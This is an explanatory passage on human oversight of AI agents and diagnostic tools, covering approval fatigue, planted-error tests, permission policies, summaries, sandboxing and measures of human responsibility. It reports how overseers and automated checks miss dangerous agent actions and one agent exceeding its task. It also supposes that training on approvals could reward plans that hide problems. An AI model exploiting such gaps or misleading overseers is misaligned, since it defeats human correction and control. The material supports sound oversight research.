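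The safety officer would now believe the tool misses nine bleeds a month instead of 16. Every step after the choice of code could be correct, so someone who reviewed only the last few steps would find nothing wrong.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that failures like these will get worse with use. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The record is too long to follow, so overseers lose track of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to people who supervise agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They blame developers who design agents around task completion and leave users to work out how to supervise them.

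They also describe how weak approvals could affect the agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of the results. A tired overseer may approve any plan that reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next overseer would be even less likely to look closely. In the hospital example, an overseer might approve a plan to "select scans with a diagnosis of bleeding" faster than one that lists a dozen codes with a question about which to include, and training on approvals would then reward the first plan even though it hides the problem.

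The paper is a position paper with no new experiment, so its argument depends on the research behind it. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews support the claim that developers take shortcuts when they supervise agents. The evidence for lasting harm to people's abilities comes mostly from studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and from programmers' own accounts of tedium. The colonoscopy studies, which measured unaided performance at work, had conflicting results. People who review agents' code every day may also get better at reviewing code.

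The training loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues label it "potential". A developer could test it by training two versions of an agent, one with users' approvals as a training signal and one without, and checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted mistakes in plans from the version trained on approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Usage data offer some evidence on whether people are adapting.

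### How often people approve, interrupt and let agents run

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

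That would be a sensible adaptation, but the data don't show that people interrupted at the right moments. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) are less reassuring. Users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They evidently do object when they have a whole approach to consider, although they may reject a plan only because they want to refine it.

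Survey evidence suggests that people who check one part of an agent's work carefully may not check the rest as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so most would have struggled to reconstruct what they had approved.

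These are self-reports. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is also often reasonable. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports too, in which about 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully and a third said they had become less careful over time.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, an overseer who examines every request and rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. An overseer who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random has the same rate but stops only about one harmful action on average. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether an overseer's trust is justified or the result of inattention, because it depends on how many requests deserve rejection as well as on how well the overseer tells them apart.

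Evaluators who plant errors know which requests are harmful, so they can measure how often people catch them. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

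Ordinary users reject about 3% of requests. If the testers rejected harmless requests at about the same rate, their sensitivity, d′, would be about 0.8. An overseer who rejected requests at random would have a d′ of 0, and one as good as the hospital's original head-scan tool would have a d′ of 2. The testers therefore did better than chance, but they were poor at recognising danger.

The testers also had less reason to care than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would make fatigue look stronger than it is. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, in which an automated check replaces most approval requests. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't make agents safe, but points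 out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. The testers caught only six of those 116 commands.

A hospital could plant errors during ordinary work, as long as approving one never led to a harmful action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses an error could take a break or be retrained. They warn that managers might also use the results to rate employees, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

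### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the case with two safeguards for the same agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The second involves more oversight but can lead to a worse outcome, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This result comes from a model of tiring reviewers and not from a study of people, but the reasoning is easy to follow:

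harmful actions caught = harmful actions × share referred to the person × share the person catches

Suppose five of an agent's 500 daily actions are harmful. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the harmful ones, the rate Anthropic found late in long sessions, stops an average of 0.25 a day. If software instead refers only 20 actions, including four of the five harmful ones, a reviewer who catches 17% of the harmful ones they see, the rate early in a session, stops an average of 0.68 a day. Reviewing fewer actions more than doubles the number caught, even though one harmful action never reaches the reviewer. But on average more than four of the five still go ahead, so a fresh reviewer also needs better information.

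Fewer approval requests can also leave people worse protected. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who were not software professionals supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

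The rules approved few of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment can't show why these participants approved more unwanted actions. A day of 18 requests may also be too short for fatigue to matter much.

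The benefit therefore depends on which requests remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several alternatives to approving every action, including reviewing plans in advance and marking irreversible actions. The hospital's programmer, for example, might review the plan carefully once and then receive one request before any change to the live database. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting the number of requests to how busy the reviewer is. Their design, for cyber defence on submarines, also records everything the software handled alone and sends some of it to a person anyway. They have not yet tested it with operators.

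An automated check like Anthropic's can select which actions to stop, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. The check's designers also choose the cut-off that trades missed dangers against false alarms, so they make part of the overseer's decision.

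### Summaries for the overseer

An agent's request can look harmless because the reason to refuse it lies several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. Sending the auditor a file is acceptable, but this one contains more than the totals.

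Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
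| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information into a summary seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the gain was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The summary made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, which are the kind people most need help catching when an agent's task is long. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind whether they had the log or the summary.

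The summaries in this experiment were always correct. When Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software needed to produce them, it detected 89% of 120 violations, so overseers would sometimes see a summary that omitted the problem. The Singapore report also mentions attacks that present harmless-looking summaries to people who have come to trust them. A summary such as "this script will change 14,000 records in the live database, and there is no copy" would still help the hospital's programmer more than the name of the script.

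### Limits on the agent and fresh reviewers

Limits on what an agent can do protect people even when nobody is paying attention. The hospital could give the agent a copy of the database with patients' names removed, and no access to the original. Approving the wrong script would then waste an hour's work at most. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59% of the answers mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of the agent's actions or a way to reverse them.

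Those answers are preferences, but there is also some evidence of how well limits work. When Hossain and colleagues used their software to block actions that it classified as forbidden or could not assess, the share of test cases in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Anthropic notes that isolating an agent takes work because someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. An agent can also go beyond its task while staying within its limits. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well.

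Rotating reviewers has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, but they cite no trial of this with agents. The decline during long sessions in Anthropic's study is a reason to expect some benefit. But testers who had seen few requests still missed most of the dangerous commands, and someone who takes over halfway through a task has to learn what the agent has done. Rotation might suit a team that reviews many short tasks better than a programmer supervising one long task.

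These remedies might not reveal that the hospital's program was using only one diagnosis code, because the agent never needed permission to choose it. The safety officer could find the mistake by checking whether the report includes a few bleeds that the tool is known to have missed, such as the one that scored 0.8.

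## Measuring the human share of an outcome

Planted errors can show whether a radiologist catches a tool's mistakes, but not how much the radiologist contributed to an ordinary month's diagnoses, most of which agree with the tool. Someone investigating causal responsibility may want a figure for that contribution. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate it, and these methods can produce very different results for the same hospital.

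### Entropy and the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how well an observer could predict a person's action from the machine's output. The person adds nothing of their own if the output always determines the action, and the decision is entirely theirs if the output does not help predict the action.

Their measure relies on entropy, which is information theory's measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A radiologist who treated every patient, or none, would have an entropy of 0, because nobody would need to guess. If the radiologist treats a proportion p of patients, the entropy of their action, X, is:

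H(X) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The human share is the part of this uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's output, Y:

Resp = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Suppose another hospital, where bleeding is more common, scans the heads of 1,000 patients. Its tool flags 150 of them. The radiologist treats 120 of the flagged patients and 30 of the other 850.

| | Treated | Not treated |
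|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 820 |

The radiologist treats 15% of the patients, so H(X) is 0.610. To find H(X|Y), the analyst first calculates H(X,Y), the uncertainty about which of the table's four cells a patient falls into. This is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the four cells, or 0.9054. The analyst then subtracts the uncertainty about the tool's output:

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) = 0.9054 − 0.6098 ≈ 0.296

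The human share is 0.296 ÷ 0.610, or about 48%. A radiologist who always followed the tool would have a share of 0%, and one who ignored it completely would have 100%.

When Douer and Meyer reported their experiments, they misprinted the last term of the subtraction as H(X). The error makes no difference in this example, because the tool flags exactly as many patients as the radiologist treats, but it matters at the original hospital. In the invented test there, the radiologist and the tool together found 82 of the 84 bleeds that the tool flagged and eight of the 16 that it missed. If the radiologist never diagnosed bleeding in a clear scan, the correct formula gives a human share of about 64%, while the misprinted one gives an impossible 141%. The share is higher there than in this example because 143 of the tool's 227 flags are false, so the radiologist still has a lot to decide after seeing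 a flag.

Researchers can also predict the share before anyone uses a system. To do this, Douer and Meyer assume that the person knows how accurate the machine is, has evidence independent of the machine's, and combines the two in the best possible way. The predicted share rises with the person's sensitivity, d′, and falls as the machine's d′ rises. In their main example, a weapon that picks out targets, the operator's share is below 20% once the machine's d′ is more than double the operator's. Such predictions would be less reliable for head scans, because the radiologist and the tool use the same image and both may miss a small bleed.

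### Two laboratory experiments

Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv who played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, a rectangle appeared on the screen and the student had to decide whether it was an intact item or a defective one. Intact items were mostly short and defective items mostly long. A red or green light showed an automated aid's classification. Students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one point for rejecting an intact item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one.

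The overlap between the two groups of lengths determined how well a student could judge unaided. Half the students had a d′ of 1 and half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student completed 100 trials with a weak aid (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3). The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice. The effective d′ in the table measures how well the student and the aid did together.

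| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible effective d′ | Actual effective d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The measured share was within 13 percentage points of the prediction in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, poor judges with a strong aid had a share of 46% instead of the predicted 12%. Their extra involvement made the results worse. They reached an effective d′ of 2.0, while copying the aid every time would have given them 2.3. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's. A manager who treated a high human share as a sign of good oversight would have been most misled by this group.

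A second experiment examined the aid's cut-off. Thirty students, all with a d′ of 1, used two aids that both had a d′ of 2.3. One aid's cut-off suited the students' scoring rules. The other's was much lower, as if its designer cared far more about missing a defect, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also showed a red light for 65% of intact ones. The predicted human share was 12% with the first aid and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%.

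The second aid's green light was right 99% of the time, so the students should nearly always have followed it, but they often didn't. Their effective d′ with this aid was 1.0, no better than they could have managed unaided.

Across both experiments, the six predicted shares correlated almost perfectly with the six measured ones (r = 0.98), so they rose and fell together, but they were not always close. In both experiments, the measured share for poor judges with the strong, matching aid was more than 30 points above the predicted one.

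After using each aid, the students rated statements about how much they had relied on it, and Douer and Meyer converted the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for how responsible they felt. In the first experiment, poor judges averaged 4.3 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one, while good judges averaged 4.9 and 3.9. In the second, the averages were 2.3 with the matching aid and 4.2 with the other. The scores correlated closely with the measured shares (r = 0.94), although they seemed to depend more on how good the students thought the aid was than on the students' own contribution.

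The students gave higher ratings, from 4.0 to 5.9, to the statement that a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". This suggests that people can feel they contributed little and still think the human in that position is responsible. It doesn't show that people hold others to a stricter standard, because the statements the students rated about themselves concerned reliance.

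### What the share leaves out

The calculation uses only the machine's outputs and the person's actions, not whether either was right. At the original hospital, part of the radiologist's 64% comes from finding eight bleeds that the tool missed. If the radiologist had instead overlooked those eight and diagnosed bleeding in eight unflagged scans that were clear, the counts in the table would be the same, so the share would still be 64%.

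Random behaviour can raise the human share. If the radiologist at the other hospital followed the tool but reversed its verdict on a random tenth of the scans, their share would be about 62%, compared with 48% for the radiologist who used judgement.

Someone who checks a tool's output carefully can still have a measured share close to zero. Suppose a tool flags 99 of the 100 bleeds in a set of 1,000 scans and raises no false alarms. A radiologist who studies every scan, agrees with every flag and finds the last bleed has a share of about 2%. If the tool made no mistakes, the same radiologist's share would be zero, and so would that of a colleague who never opened a scan.

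This is a problem for Douer and Meyer's suggestion that the measure could show how meaningful a person's control is, which assumes that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility for the outcome. The careful checker can change any diagnosis and knows when to, which is most of what control means, while someone who overrules at random has a large share without exercising any judgement. The measure also ignores time. It gives the same result whether an operator has to approve each action or only has a chance to veto it, and whether a bleed is found immediately or after three hours in the queue.

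The rest of the total partly reflects human decisions. At the original hospital, the 36% not attributed to the radiologist reflects decisions people made about labels, training data and the cut-off. In the second experiment, changing only the cut-off raised the students' share from 43% to 85%. A designer can therefore increase the user's apparent responsibility by making the aid less useful, and the result will not show the designer's part.

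### The cheese factory

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. A sensor alerts the control-room operator when a tank is empty, and the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a tank as empty when it still contains milk, and an operator who believes the alert ruins the milk by flushing the tank.

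An alert was correct 99.975% of the time, whereas the operators thought they could judge from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. After an alert, even a tank that an operator believed held milk had a 99.8% chance of being empty. Walking over to check would cost 750 shekels in lost production, and wrongly flushing a tank would cost about 5,040. The average loss would therefore be about 748 shekels from checking and 11 from flushing. An operator who wanted to minimise losses would obey every alert, so the human share is zero.

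The researchers then asked five employees about an imagined incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank. The control-room operator thought the imagined operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker thought the imagined operator was fully or almost fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these views anecdotal because the sample was so small, but warn that managers may blame operators for rightly trusting a reliable system.

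The managers had a point, however. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts about four hours, so this alert was much less believable than most. The calculation used the average reliability of all alerts. It also compared only flushing the tank with walking over to it, although three respondents pointed out that the operator could have called the supervisor, who was away from the control room. A share of zero may be correct for the operator's work as a whole but still be a poor description of what happened that day.

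### Measures for a single event

A review board usually has to examine a single event, which has no distribution of actions from which to calculate entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events in which the person made the final decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was, given everything the person knew.

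The information measure compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one based only on the machine's output, one based only on the person's observations, and one that combines the two. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger their share. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, a machine's alarm alone would justify an estimate of 72%, but the person sees strong evidence to the contrary, which alone would justify only 1%. The best combined estimate is 8%, much closer to the person's, so 79% of the information came from the person. The person dismisses the alarm, which turns out to be genuine, but dismissing it was still reasonable given the 8% probability and the values in the example.

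The same method applies to the patient whose bleed scored 0.8. Suppose the radiologist opened the scan, saw a faint bright patch and dismissed it as calcium. The patch alone would have justified a 50% probability of bleeding, and the absence of a flag alone 2%. If the two were independent, the combined probability would be 16%, and about 41% of the information would have come from the radiologist.

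Whether it was reasonable to dismiss the patch depends on how bad a missed bleed is. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 0.16 × 5 = 0.80 from dismissing the patch and 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 from diagnosing a bleed. Dismissing the patch was the better choice, so that decision scores 100%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the expected loss from dismissing the patch rises to 3.2, and Douer and Meyer's formula gives a score of e^(0.84 − 3.2), or about 9%.

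The designers' decision to hide the tool's scores would also have made dismissing the patch, a poor choice, look reasonable to the radiologist. If the tool had shown its score of 0.8 instead of just withholding a flag, the combined probability would have been about 40%. With a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, dismissing the patch would then have scored only about 24%.

These percentages look more precise than they are. Nobody can determine afterward exactly how convincing the patch looked to the radiologist. The reasonableness score also depends on the units. If someone valued a miss at −200 and a false alarm at −10, the ratio would still be 20 to 1, but the 9% would fall to almost zero. An investigator would learn more from testing a range of plausible values than from calculating a single score.

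### Pivotal votes

An older approach considers what would have had to be different for one person's action to decide the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, observe that someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the victory than someone who votes for the winner of a 6–5 election. Their rule is:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

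N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's action pivotal, meaning that reversing it would reverse the outcome. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already pivotal, so N = 0 and each winning voter's responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so N = 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6 (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*).

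Suppose three radiologists label a training scan by majority vote, and all three wrongly label it "no bleeding". Each vote would be pivotal only if one other radiologist switched, so each radiologist has a responsibility of 1/2. Had the vote been two to one, the two who were wrong would each have had a responsibility of 1. The responsibilities in the unanimous case add up to 1.5, so these figures can't be used to divide blame or compensation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities.

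Unlike the entropy measure, this rule can include designers. If the radiologist dismissed the bleed that scored 0.8, the radiologist's responsibility is 1, because a different diagnosis would have changed the outcome. A cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged the bleed. If that flag would have changed the diagnosis, the engineer who chose the cut-off also has a responsibility of 1.

A person's measured responsibility depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives the example of one voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three, all cast for the same winner. If the first voter could have split the eight votes four to four, the second voter's three would have been decisive, so the second voter has a responsibility of 1/2. If the first voter has to cast all eight together, the other three cannot change the result, and the second voter has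 no responsibility. In the hospital example, the analyst must likewise decide whether a cut-off of 0.5 was a real option for the engineer.

The rule also assumes that the analyst knows all the facts, including ones the people involved did not. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. Chockler gives the example of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, though none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

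Douer and Meyer object that the rule requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, so a designer cannot use it to estimate a user's contribution in advance. They add that people and machines usually do interdependent work instead of casting separate votes. These objections are good reasons not to use the rule for design, but they matter less to someone investigating a known event.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. None of the three radiologists who agreed on the wrong label could have guaranteed a different result alone, so none would be responsible. The engineer could not have guaranteed a correct diagnosis either, because the radiologist might have dismissed a flag.

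### What the person would have done alone

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares what happened with what a person would have done without the AI. The method is meant for systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. The paper calls an error "avoidable" if the person alone would have got the case right, and "inevitable" if the person would have made the same error.

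| | AI referred the case | AI decided the case itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable error | The person is responsible | The AI and the designers of the referral rule are responsible |
| Avoidable error | The AI and the designers of the referral rule are responsible | The AI and the designers of the referral rule are responsible |

In one entry, the method holds the AI and the designers responsible for not referring the case to a person, even though the person would have made the same error. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a responsible AI should always consider whether a person might help. That judgement about how designers should behave doesn't follow from the causal comparison.

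In a trial on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, no person took part. A stronger neural network stood in for the doctor, and a weaker one served as the AI. The system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable but not referred, and 2 were inevitable and referred. The simulated doctor was therefore responsible for only the last two. The trial shows that errors in each category can be counted, but not how a tired doctor would respond to an AI's suggestion.

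This gap matters because of automation bias. Suppose the AI refers a case along with its own wrong answer, and the doctor accepts that answer but would have rejected it if working alone. By definition the error is avoidable, so the method assigns all the responsibility to the AI and the designers and none to the doctor, even though the doctor made the final decision. Some people would consider that fair to the doctor, and others would say it excuses carelessness.

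The original hospital's test shows how much the methods can differ. The radiologist and tool together missed ten bleeds, two that the tool had flagged and eight that it had not. If a flag counts as a referral, Qi and colleagues' method makes the radiologist responsible for the two flagged misses, and the tool and its designers for the other eight. Under the pivotality rule, the radiologist has a responsibility of 1 for each of the ten, because a different diagnosis would have changed the outcome. The entropy measure attributes 64% of the month's decisions to the radiologist, but it does not measure responsibility for the ten misses.

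Qi and colleagues' result is the hardest to defend here because their method assumes that no person sees unreferred cases, whereas this radiologist opened all eight unflagged scans. The comparison with unaided work is still useful because it shows that four patients would have been better off if the radiologist had never seen the tool's output.

### Contributions to AI-generated text

When a person uses a language model to write, much of their contribution comes before the machine's output, in the instructions and material they provide. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how much the person's input, x, helps to predict the finished text, y:

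human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) ÷ I(y)

I(y) measures how unexpected the text is without the person's input. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model would produce the text without that input. I(y|x) is the same measure when the model is given the input. If I(y) is 1,000 bits for a poem and I(y|x) is 200 bits, the input accounts for 800 of the 1,000 bits, so the human contribution is 80%.

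Xie and colleagues had language models produce news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents from different amounts of human material. The measured human contribution was highest when a model polished a complete human text, lower when it worked from a summary, and lower still when it had only a title or subject. In real ChatGPT conversations, one editing request scored 92.86% and one creative-writing request scored 16.14%. The researchers also tested whether telling a model to choose rare words or imitate human writing would inflate the score, and it made little difference.

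Three human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and decided which text in each pair had the greater human contribution. Their majority view matched the measure in 95.93% of the pairs. This agreement is less impressive because the researchers included only pairs whose measured contributions differed by more than 10 percentage points, and because the instructions defined human contribution as the proportion of information that came from the human input. The annotators were therefore checking whether the formula matched its own definition in fairly clear cases, not giving an independent opinion of what counts as a contribution.

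The measured contribution can also change when the person does the same work. It falls if the model writes a longer text from the same title, or if the person chooses a setting that makes the model's wording more random. Someone who pastes in another writer's article and asks for light editing could score close to 100%. Xie and colleagues caution against equating information with creativity or originality.

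Xie and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the finished text. It estimates the least a person must have contributed, assuming that some unknown input made the text reasonably likely. This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs. But the same text could have come from a short instruction or a complete draft, so readers can't tell from the estimate what a particular writer did. The estimate can also be negative, which Xie and colleagues interpret as little or no necessary human contribution.

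For oversight, the formula's main omission is what people do after the machine produces something. Suppose the safety officer asks a model for 20 versions of a warning about the head-scan tool, rejects 19 because they understate the risk, and sends the remaining one unchanged. The formula would count only the request as the officer's contribution. Douer and Meyer's entropy measure could be applied to the 20 decisions to accept or reject a version, but it would leave out the request. An investigator would need records of both the request and the decisions to describe what the officer contributed.

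## When the person who answers is not the person who acts

The hospital's review board will ask the radiologist to explain a missed bleed, whatever share of the month's diagnoses a calculation attributes to the radiologist. But the AI tool sorted the reading list, an engineer chose the cut-off, and the hospital's managers accepted that cut-off. Cognitive engineers have studied such arrangements since the 1980s because these arrangements create extra work for whoever has to answer for the result. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for it.

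### The double bind

In the early 1980s, companies were building expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) examines a hypothetical one that asks its user for data, works out a solution and offers it to the user, who accepts or overrides it. The system's designers have concentrated on making it usually right, and have left people to gather the data and filter out bad answers.

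The user is still responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine. Woods doubted that this authority meant much in practice, because the user can only accept or reject a finished answer. Users may reject everything and look for reasons to call the machine unreliable if they fear blame for its mistakes, or accept everything if they fear blame for a wrong override. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind" and cited earlier reports of it from simpler decision aids and automated control systems. By contrast, people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

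A careful user could solve each problem alone and then compare answers with the machine. Woods objected that this merely duplicates the machine's work, and the user faces the double bind again whenever the answers differ. Woods preferred machines that give a person evidence to weigh. The head-scan tool could do this by displaying its scores.

### The hidden work of answering for others

Later researchers call the general problem an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one party has to carry out a task and another is responsible for the result. "Responsible" means that an organisation, regulator or court will hold that party to account. The responsible party then has to monitor the other, find out what they did and perhaps intervene. A plan that lists only who does what leaves out this work. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* includes such mismatches, along with workload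 and interruptions, among eight measurable issues in dividing work between people and machines.

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, estimated how much work mismatches create. They simulated three aircraft approaching a runway at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. One came from the west and two from the east, and the two streams later merged. The simulation had four agents, namely the three flight crews and one air traffic controller. The researchers sorted the work into eight groups of actions and divided these between air and ground in five ways:

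| Division | Flight crews | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | All eight groups |
| 2 | Height, steering and aircraft configuration | The other five |
| 3 | As in division 2, plus speed control | The other four |
| 4 | As in division 3, plus managing the sideways route | The other three |
| 5 | All eight groups | Nothing |

They used the same five divisions for authority and responsibility, and tried all 25 combinations. Authority and responsibility matched in five of these. In the other 20, somebody was responsible for actions that somebody else performed. At one extreme, the crews performed all the actions and the controller was responsible for all of them.

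Whenever one agent performed an action that another was responsible for, the software gave the responsible agent a monitoring action. In one run, the crews controlled their own speed but the controller was responsible for it. The controller had three bursts of heavy monitoring, the last of which began just as a busy period of other tasks was ending.

When Ijtsma and colleagues added up tasks and monitoring, the total demands on each agent depended more on who was responsible than on who acted. A designer who moved tasks from the controller to the crews might therefore relieve the controller less than expected if the controller was still responsible for those tasks. Ordinary tasks required the most information exchange when air and ground shared the work fairly evenly, and the agents had to exchange even more when one acted and another was responsible.

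The simulated agents were designed to act immediately and never make a mistake, so any excessive demand had to come from how the work was divided. Because they made no mistakes, monitoring never uncovered an error that somebody had to correct. The monitoring actions were placeholders that recorded that a check was needed, but not how long it would take or how hard it would be. Real controllers might skip many of the checks.

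The simulation also assumed that a responsible agent checks every action, so it can't show that people do. If each check counts as much as an action, this rule alone would give acting and being responsible equal weight. The greater effect of responsibility presumably came from details of the Schiphol scenario and might be smaller in other scenarios.

### Mismatches in the head-scan case

An analyst can look for mismatches without a simulation by asking, for each task, who carries it out and who would have to explain a bad result. Suppose the answers at the hospital are as follows:

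| Task | Who carries it out | Who answers for the result | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which scans are urgent | The tool, using the developer's cut-off | The radiologist | Looking through unflagged scans early |
| Correcting a decline in accuracy | The developer, by retraining the tool | The safety officer | Counting missed bleeds and pressing for changes |
| Recording final diagnoses | The radiologists | The safety officer, who reports the totals | Finding and filling gaps in the records |
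| Choosing new scanners | Hospital managers | The developer, if it guaranteed the tool's accuracy | Asking about new equipment and testing the tool on its images |
| Choosing a treatment | The radiologist | The radiologist | None |

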